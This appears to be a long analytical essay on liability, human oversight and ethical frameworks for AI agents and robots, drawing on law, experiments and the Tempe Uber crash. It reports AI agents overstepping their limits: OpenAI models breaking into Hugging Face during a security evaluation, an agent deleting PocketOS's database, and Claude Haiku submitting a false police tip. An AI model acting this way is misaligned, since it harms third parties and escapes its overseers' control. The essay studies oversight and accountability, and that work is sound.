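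The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. If a victim proved that a company had been careless, courts could have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI system's output, provided the link was reasonably likely. This would have helped people whom the product rules don't cover, such as a job applicant rejected by biased software. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law still governs these claims, and the applicant may have to prove every causal link.

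### After agents left their tests

American officials relied mainly on existing law after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. In September he said that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson also criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability. If somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

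This is a good answer to a company that blames its agent, but the hammer comparison fits the July incident imperfectly, because OpenAI had told its models to complete a security evaluation, not to attack Hugging Face. The models were still OpenAI's, but a court would have to decide what the company had done wrong. Ferguson's other main point, that "audit trails tell the real story", is more useful here. Zweifel-Keegan takes it to mean that companies will need records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such records would help a court work out what the company should have foreseen.

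Ferguson had earlier objected to holding an AI developer liable. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. The agency cancelled the order after he became chairman. The two positions are consistent because Rytr's customers would have chosen to write fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself.

By early October the FTC had reportedly opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* says the agency planned to seek testimony from executives.

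Fifteen state attorneys general acted sooner, telling OpenAI in August to preserve all its records of the intrusion. In their letter, quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026), they wrote that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law. The Iowa Attorney General's announcement of the letter, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), accused OpenAI of releasing an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight".

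The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena later that month. California also opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

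The states' complaint is about missing controls, so they don't need to show that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would also have difficulty arguing that this type of harm was unforeseeable, because a company that tests how well a model can break into computers knows the model might break into one it wasn't supposed to.

Criminal law differs because many offences require intention. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators but warned that hacking laws are poorly suited to them. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access without permission. If nobody at a company intended the intrusion, it may not matter how easily the company could have foreseen it.

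Officials disagree about whether existing law is enough. Ferguson said this was not the time for new laws. Two days earlier, 26 attorneys general had signed a letter asking Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). They argued that the escapes from testing showed the industry could not police itself.

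### Risky agents, dangerous animals and electronic persons

In 2024, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin described AI systems as *risky agents without intentions*. If liability depended on what an AI intended, a company could escape it by giving a machine the work that an employee used to do. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the people and companies behind the machine to objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. The law already treats many employers this way, making them pay for harm their employees do at work, whatever the employers intended.

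The main objection is that requiring proof of intention often protects people. In the United States, for example, a politician can win a libel case only by proving that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This rule protects honest mistakes in political debate, and replacing it with a test of reasonable care would make it riskier to publish anything with an AI system's help. A legislature could reduce that risk by using objective standards for compensation while still requiring intention for punishment.

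Other writers compare robots with animals, which also act without instructions and can't pay for the harm they do. *Robots as Animals* (Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu, 2009) develops this comparison. In England, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for any damage it does. The keeper of a horse or dog is strictly liable only under narrower conditions, including that the keeper knew about the relevant dangerous trait. A keeper can be liable without having foreseen the events that led to the damage. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses into breaking out of their field at night, and one collided with a car. Nobody found out what had frightened them, but the House of Lords held their keepers liable because horses are known to bolt when they panic.

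In 2020 the European Parliament recommended a version of this for AI, in which operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury. "Operators" included the user who runs a system and the company that provides continuing support. A victim could claim the full amount from either, and the two would divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk. The clinic might pay most of it if it had sent the robot into a crowded ward against instructions, and the manufacturer might if an overnight update had changed how the robot responds to doors.

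The animal comparison is weak because a keeper usually controls a dog and knows its temperament better than anyone else. A clinic may know very little about its robot, and the manufacturer can change the robot's behavior overnight with a software update. The law of animals also treats each animal separately. In many American states, an owner becomes strictly liable once she knows that her dog is dangerous, often because it has bitten somebody. If one of 5,000 identical robots injures someone, the manufacturer learns something about all of them, but the other clinics may hear nothing. The comparison works better if the manufacturer counts as a keeper too, but the court would then spend much of its time deciding how much control the manufacturer and the clinic each had.

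*Limited legal personhood* would make the machine itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, creating "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. Legal personhood in this sense doesn't require feelings, since a company is already a legal person that can own money and lose it in court. Quoine had made the more modest suggestion that the court treat trading programs as their owners' legal agents. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019), the trial judge refused to personify purely deterministic software.

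The strongest objection to legal personhood for robots is that it would protect the people behind the machine. A manufacturer could register each robot as a person with £1,000 in its account. A patient awarded £200,000 for her injuries would then collect only £1,000, while the manufacturer kept its profits. The law could require every robot to carry enough insurance, but it could also require the manufacturer or the clinic to buy that insurance without making the robot a person.

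Legal personhood is more useful if an agent has no owner to sue. Shipping law has long handled a similar problem by letting someone with a claim against a ship ask a court to seize and sell it, even if the owner is abroad or hard to identify. A court could similarly freeze any money an ownerless agent controls, though a victim would get nothing if the agent had already spent it.

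## Whether people can oversee systems they cannot predict

*Human oversight* means monitoring by people who can understand, correct or stop a system in use. They do not need to predict what the system will do, just as a lifeguard does not need to know in advance which swimmer will get into trouble. But they do need to be watching, recognise a problem, and intervene in time. Oversight often fails because an organisation gives someone the job without the means to do it.

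### What an overseer needs

Suppose the clinic asks a porter to supervise the parcel robot from a screen. To stop it from holding a fire door open, she must know that the door is open, understand that the robot might not close it, and have the authority to interrupt a delivery. She must also be paying attention and have time to act before smoke reaches the stairs.

Variation between runs mainly makes it hard for the robot's supervisor to stay attentive. If the robot leaves fire doors alone on 999 trips out of 1,000, she rarely needs to intervene, but she can't tell which trip will need her. If the robot's behaviour is fixed but opaque, she has trouble understanding what it is doing. When it stops in a doorway, it might be waiting for the lift, broken down or about to move, so she doesn't know whether to step in. If the robot keeps learning after release, her knowledge of it can become outdated.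 Her training described the robot as it was in March, and she may not find out that it has changed until it does something new.

An overseer's time to act depends more on the machine's speed than on its predictability, and her authority depends more on her employer. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) lists speed among the main reasons why nobody answers for AI agents, because the agents act faster than people can intercept them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Speed matters more when a machine is unpredictable, because its overseer can't decide beforehand when to step in and has to work out what is happening as it happens.

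### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act tries to secure most of these conditions by law. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
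- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

The word "safe" is important, because a stop button that froze the parcel robot in a doorway would leave the fire door open.

The list covers information, understanding and authority fairly well, but it does not mention time. An overseer with every power on the list could still be unable to use any of them if she had only half a second to act. The list's only requirement about attention is that the overseer can stay aware of her own bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether this duty, which falls on the provider, adequately addresses design and context as causes of over-reliance. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority,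 but it does not limit how many cases each overseer has to check.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate. If each person misses one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. If the second person trusts the first instead of checking, the rate stays at one in five.

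None of these requirements applies yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them six days before the deadline, according to National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* states that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

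### Experiments on over-reliance

An older experiment shows why reliable machines are hard to oversee. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. People noticed about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low reliability. A machine is easier to oversee when it fails often enough to keep people suspicious, but people wouldn't choose a less reliable machine for that reason.

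Awareness does not solve the problem, according to a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor received six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Some of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other group, since nobody worked without AI. The trial also can't show how much the training helped, because every doctor had it. Still, lawmakers who rely on awareness should expect trained people to miss errors.

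The effort of correcting a machine also affects how well people oversee it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task in which they checked an AI system's suggestions. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An employer who wants careful checking should therefore make it as easy to reject an output as to accept it.

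Relying on a machine can also prevent people from gaining the understanding they need to oversee it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant scored 50% and the other group scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need most when checking an AI system's code.

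Oversight can improve results when people know something the machine does not. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. The people checking the reviews evidently overruled the machine at the wrong times. A clinic's safety officer is more like the people classifying birds, since she knows about fire doors and the robot does not.

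### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had modified to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

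| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
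| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. According to the NTSB, whenever the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out where she was going. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a marked crossing. Nothing in this explanation depends on chance. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its drivers said they routinely met people who crossed away from marked crossings. The company could have foreseen this type of failure, even if nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classifications.

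Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

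Uber had removed almost everything that could have made up for an inattentive driver. Its system waited a second before emergency braking to avoid reacting violently to false alarms, and it didn't warn the driver during that second. If the maximum braking it was permitted could no longer prevent a collision, it did not brake hard to soften the impact. Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but Uber had this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations on Herzberg's movements, a car with Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

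About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In less than a year, Uber's occasional checks had caught 18 drivers using their phones.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

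Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", in a letter quoted in Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The prosecutor returned the case to prosecutors in the Phoenix area to decide on charges (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

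Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had made an eventual crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee.

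### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, though the operator may have had little control over what happened. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

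One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level in the reactor. Other readings misled the operators, and they switched off the emergency pumps. Early press reports blamed human error, though managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and the designers had not given the operators the information they needed.

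Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to regain control. Airbus already knew about this problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish points out that under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be at fault. But pilots who seldom fly by hand lose the skills they need to take over.

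Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. Nearly two years passed between the first overdose and wide publicity, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that crumple zones form most easily right after a highly public accident, before anyone has examined the design.

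Tempe fits the idea less well than these cases do. Elish wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at the car's own display. Vasquez had the training and authority to stop the car, and would have had a clear view of Herzberg if she had looked, so it is hard to call her blameless. But the NTSB's review of earlier research found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and are worse at it when failures are rare. Uber's safety plan relied on a person to do this monitoring, and the company then removed the other safeguards. It was reasonable to blame Vasquez, but treating her inattention as the only punishable failure meant that Uber was not held sufficiently accountable for its decisions.

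### Workers who answer for a machine

Most people held responsible for a machine's decisions never go to court over them. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where a system allocated work or recommended decisions. The doctors could overrule their systems and kept responsibility for the result, but the finance workers had to explain decisions they had not made. One banker said the system approves or refuses a loan, but "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer".

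Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could only apologize to the one who was refused. Other bankers knew that some customers had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or a natural disaster, but had few ways to enter this in the system. The bankers lacked both understanding and authority, so keeping them in the process added very little oversight.

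In the third group, workers could sometimes reject the machine's output, but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that once the system had made a recommendation, any other choice felt like "the decision that needs defending". This resembles the experiment in which people who had to supply corrections accepted more errors. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these arrangements are, and all the explainers-of-record worked in finance, so the study can't separate the effects of the role from those of the industry. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a similar finding from a larger field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Having to justify decisions often pushed workers to go along with the machine, unless they had a continuing chance to learn from those who received the explanations.

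Management experts are divided on how to prevent this. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. According to SmarterArticles, 72% agreed. The organisers recommended naming a human who is accountable for every decision, but also governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because naming a person is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. If the named person can't change or stop the agent, naming them creates a crumple zone.

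Sometimes nobody is watching the system. In July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A stop button would not have helped, because nobody who could have pressed it knew that the model was submitting the tip.

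### Overseeing limits instead of single actions

Defenders of oversight can reply that these failures discredit only the form in which a person watches or approves each action. They propose that people set limits on what the machine may do, check samples of what it has done, and keep the power to stop it.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, after the crash, it kept its cars to a one-mile loop and lowered their top speed from 45 mph to 25. With the braking force that police measured in Tempe, this cuts the stopping distance from about 22 metres to about 7, not counting the driver's reaction time. The lower speed gives the overseer more time without requiring her to predict what the car will do. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second employee back in the car, and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several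 seconds. Google's self-driving project went further and gave up on cars that hand control to a person in difficult moments, because it could not reasonably solve the handover problem.

Reviewing a random sample of actions makes better use of limited attention than approving every one. Suppose an office agent takes 2,000 actions a day. A person who approved them all in a working day of a little over eight hours would have 15 seconds for each. In the same time, she could examine 100 randomly chosen actions for five minutes each. If 1% of the agent's actions are faulty and she recognises every fault she examines, her chance of finding at least one is about 63% on the first day (1 − 0.99^100) and about 95% within three days. She can also look for patterns across actions. For example, a restaurant worker in Lee and colleagues' study did not object to any single assignment, but wanted to know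 why the system always gave one colleague the same station.

However, sampling finds faults only after they have happened, and it is of little use against rare disasters. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 actions, a reviewer would need to examine about 300,000. Preventing rare and irreversible harms requires limits on what the system can do, such as the 48-hour delay that Railway now applies to deletions. Anthropic likewise suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the Philadelphia tip and similar incidents.

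Some users seem to be moving away from approving single actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This suggests that they were still paying attention, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

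Limits work only if somebody keeps them up to date. The consultancy BCG warns that companies may give a successful agent more autonomy or new abilities without a comprehensive review. A robot that learns in use can make its limits outdated without any such decision, so its overseers need to repeat their checks as it changes. They also have to think of the right limits, since a clinic that never considered fire doors, for example, will not have a rule about them.

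A person's power to stop a machine also depends on what happens to her afterward. If the porter stops the parcel robot, medicine arrives late, and the stop may turn out to have been unnecessary. If her manager reprimands her for a false alarm, she will probably hesitate the next time, even though she has a stop button and the authority to press it.

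## What ethical frameworks should require

A porter with a stop button can't make up for a manufacturer's failure to test its robot in a building like hers. Ethical frameworks, meaning the codes, standards and laws that set duties for people who build and use machines, can deal with such problems earlier. The proposed weapons treaty would ban some machines, but most frameworks set conditions instead. A condition helps only if it suits the kind of unpredictability involved.

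### Limits on change after release

A ban on learning in use would keep a machine's test results up to date, but a medical device that never changes would go on making the same mistakes. Since December 2022, American law has allowed a compromise called a *predetermined change control plan*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device together with a list of planned changes. If it approves both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

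The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) illustrates this with an invented device, software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Suppose the original version catches 90% of real emergencies, and the manufacturer will accept a drop of less than two percentage points. The process has five steps:

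1. The manufacturer describes the change. It also states how often updates will come, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and installing the update. The protocol sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test cases separate from the training data.
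3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each planned change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of its decision on the device.
5. The manufacturer retrains and tests the software. If the new version passes, the manufacturer installs it, updates the labelling and informs users. If it fails because of the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install it.

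In one variant of the example, the retrained software turns out to predict emergencies. Although this is an improvement, the plan did not include it, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can market the device for that purpose. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally can't legally sell the device, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

The protocol should compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one, because small losses add up. If each update were allowed to be two points worse than the last, five updates could take the software from 90% to 80% without failing a test.

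The 2025 version of the FDA's guidance recommends the same three documents. AliveCor, for example, has a plan for its software, which uses deep neural networks to interpret ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity. According to the consultancy Innolitics (2026), the plan allows the company to retrain the networks' weights but not to change their architecture. The weights contain everything the networks have learned, so the tests in the protocol are mainly what limit how much the software can change.

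Those tests need many patients. Suppose the manufacturer of the alarm software tests the old and new versions on separate groups, and both catch exactly 90% of emergencies. For the manufacturer to be 95% confident that the new version is less than two percentage points worse, 1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n) must be below 0.02, which requires about 1,730 emergencies in each group. Testing both versions on the same patients would reduce the number. A company that collects data from 100 hospitals could record enough emergencies. But if the software adapted separately to each hospital, a hospital with ten emergencies a week would need more than three years to test a single update.

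This may help explain why the plans have mostly covered occasional updates. In November 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. Yet in 2023 the FDA had cleared software for the iLet insulin pump that sets doses itself and learns a user's needs over time. The software calculates a dose every five minutes, according to Innolitics, and the FDA's record of its September 2023 clearance shows no change control plan. The agency presumably regards the pump's adjustments as a fixed algorithm working normally. The distinction makes little difference to the patient, because past doses may be a poor guide to future ones in either case.

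Most manufacturers of AI devices don't use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied the years 2023 to 2025 and found a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A provider that substantially modifies such a system must reassess whether it complies with the Act. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documents don't count as substantial. The provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased output influences what the system learns next. For instance, software that ranks job applicants may learn from who gets hired. If managers mostly hire the people it ranks highly,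 it will get little evidence that it ranked others too low.

The European rule is weaker than the American one on outside review. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring, providers do the assessment themselves, so no outsider has to approve the planned changes. A provider could write that its system "will learn more efficient working methods", which might cover almost any change. Frameworks should require outside review, a pass mark set in advance, and a saved copy of the last good version. They should also require a list of things that no update may change, such as the parcel robot's behaviour at fire doors.

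### Evidence before release

Change control assumes that the first version was good enough to serve as a standard, which isn't always true. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that ordinary use quickly exposed faults that earlier testing had missed. AliveCor's software reached the market without clinical testing because the FDA did not require it.

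Repeated trials are the natural way to measure variation between runs, but where the manufacturer holds them matters as much as how many it holds. Suppose the parcel robot fails on 2% of trips on average, and its failure rate varies between buildings with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the manufacturer tests it in m buildings with k trips in each, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is

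√(0.0004/m + 0.0192/(mk))

where 0.0004 is the variance between buildings and 0.0192 is the variance within them. A thousand trips in one building give a standard error of about 2 points, which is as large as the failure rate itself. Twenty trips in each of 50 buildings give about 0.5 points for the same number of trips. A framework that asks only for "a thousand successful trials" therefore encourages manufacturers to run the less informative test.

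Even well-designed trials can only check for problems that somebody has thought of. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the difference between what designers intend and what they specify the *semantic gap*. The parcel robot's designers intended it to leave escape routes clear, but they may never have written this down. A human courier wouldn't have needed to be told. Burton and colleagues give three causes of this gap: the surroundings are too complex to describe fully, the system itself is complex and changeable, and it takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement.

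Burton and colleagues trace two further gaps to the same causes. Designers who can't fully specify a machine's behaviour lack some of the control and knowledge that responsibility requires, which creates a *responsibility gap*. There can also be a *liability gap*, because an employer has to pay for harm done by a careless porter, but a robot can't legally be careless. Burton and colleagues propose closing the liability gap by making the robot's user liable as if the robot were an employee.

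Stated operating conditions narrow the semantic gap because they leave designers less of the world to describe. Car makers, for example, may restrict automated driving to certain motorways in good weather, or to parts of a city they have mapped in detail. The clinic could likewise keep its robot out of corridors with fire doors. Such restrictions make a machine less useful, since the robot, for instance, might no longer be able to reach the third floor.

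An *assurance case*, or safety case, combines the evidence and conditions in one argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, requires one. For the parcel robot, the main claim might be that it never holds a fire door open for more than ten seconds. The manufacturer could support this with its trials in 50 buildings and the assumption that every fire door has a tag the robot can read. Writing down the assumption lets a clinic without such tags see that the argument doesn't apply to its building. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) likewise conclude in *Assured Autonomy* that assurance depends on context and is "not once and for all".

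ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, and a robot that holds a door open because it learned to do so isn't malfunctioning. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that cause harm while working as designed. But an assurance case can still omit a danger that its writers didn't consider. Uber's engineers could have written a long assurance case for the car in Tempe without mentioning pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings.

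Burton and colleagues propose looking for more of these omissions through *reflective equilibrium*, a method named by the philosopher John Rawls. A group of engineers, experienced users and perhaps lawyers judges borderline cases, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to get around an obstacle. They compare these judgements with their general principles and revise either until the two agree. Simulations can supply cases in which every available action is risky. The method should work well for disagreements that people already know about, but it can't address a case that neither the group nor the simulations have produced. Burton and colleagues also accept that it doesn't settle responsibility for events after the design stage.

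Sometimes the best evidence is unavailable before release. One of the paper's case studies is AI Clinician, a learned system that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It uses 48 measurements to place a patient in one of 750 states, then picks one of five dose levels for each treatment, giving 18,750 combinations of state and treatment. Testing its advice on patients might endanger them, so researchers estimated the results from old records. But the system generally recommended more of the drugs and less fluid than patients had received, so the records probably contain the fewest examples of the treatments that need testing.

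The system also uses only the information that staff enter in the record, so it might recommend more fluid for a patient who any doctor in the room could see already had too much. Frameworks should therefore treat the first months of use as a further test, with few patients, close monitoring and a duty to revise the assurance case if its assumptions prove wrong.

### Ethical limits inside the machine

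Some researchers propose that the machine itself check each new goal before acting on it. This check is meant to address unforeseen behaviour, which tests and operating conditions handle badly.

In *What if*, Rolf and Crook imagine household robots that set themselves goals their designers never considered. One might bake a cake because cakes make its owner happy. Another might injure a neighbour's dog while trying to silence it because the barking annoys the robot's owner. Rolf and Crook doubt that a fixed set of rules could cover such cases, because designers who could anticipate every situation could also have listed every goal.

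In their proposal, the robot estimates how much future reward each possible state of the world would bring. The reward comes partly from meeting the robot's own needs, such as keeping itself running, and partly from social signals such as acceptance, empathy and obedience. The state with the highest estimate becomes a candidate goal, and the robot adopts it if the estimate is high enough. The robot evaluates an owner's instruction in the same way, with the reward for obedience raising the estimate. It then learns from people's reactions which goals they find acceptable.

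The limit is only as reliable as the robot's predictions. Suppose pleasing the owner adds 5 points and injuring the dog subtracts 100. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance of injury, silencing the dog scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the robot does it. If the real chance is 30%, the score should have been 5 − 30 = −25. The robot's estimate is most likely to be wrong in a new situation, which is also when its owner most needs the limit to work.

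Rolf and Crook did not test the idea, even in simulation, and don't argue that anyone should build such robots. They also admit that a robot that learns ethics from people could fail as people do, citing Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They are less worried about sub-goals, which they think must stay within the design because a person chose the original goal. That may be true of older planning programs with a fixed list of actions, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was pursuing a sub-goal.

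Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, did test a learned limit, though not on a real robot. Their "ethical governor" is a small language model that reads a description of a robot arm's task and estimates the probability p that the task is unethical. It then calculates a risk score:

R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U measures the model's uncertainty. It equals 1 minus the larger of the probabilities the model assigns to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". V is the variance of those two probabilities. If both are 0.5, U is 0.5 and V is 0, so R is 0.4. The arm carries out the task if R is below a chosen threshold and otherwise moves to a safe position.

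With only two categories, U and V in the formula depend entirely on p, and R always rises as p rises. Comparing R with a threshold therefore gives the same decisions as comparing p with some other threshold, so the extra terms can't make the robot more careful with an uncertain case than with one that has a higher p.

The researchers trained the model on everyday moral judgements and tested it on 2,782 examples it had not seen. It classified about 73% correctly. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable examples, or about a third, and blocked 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. The researchers also tried it on written descriptions of simulated robot tasks and reported that tasks involving possible physical harm consistently received high scores.

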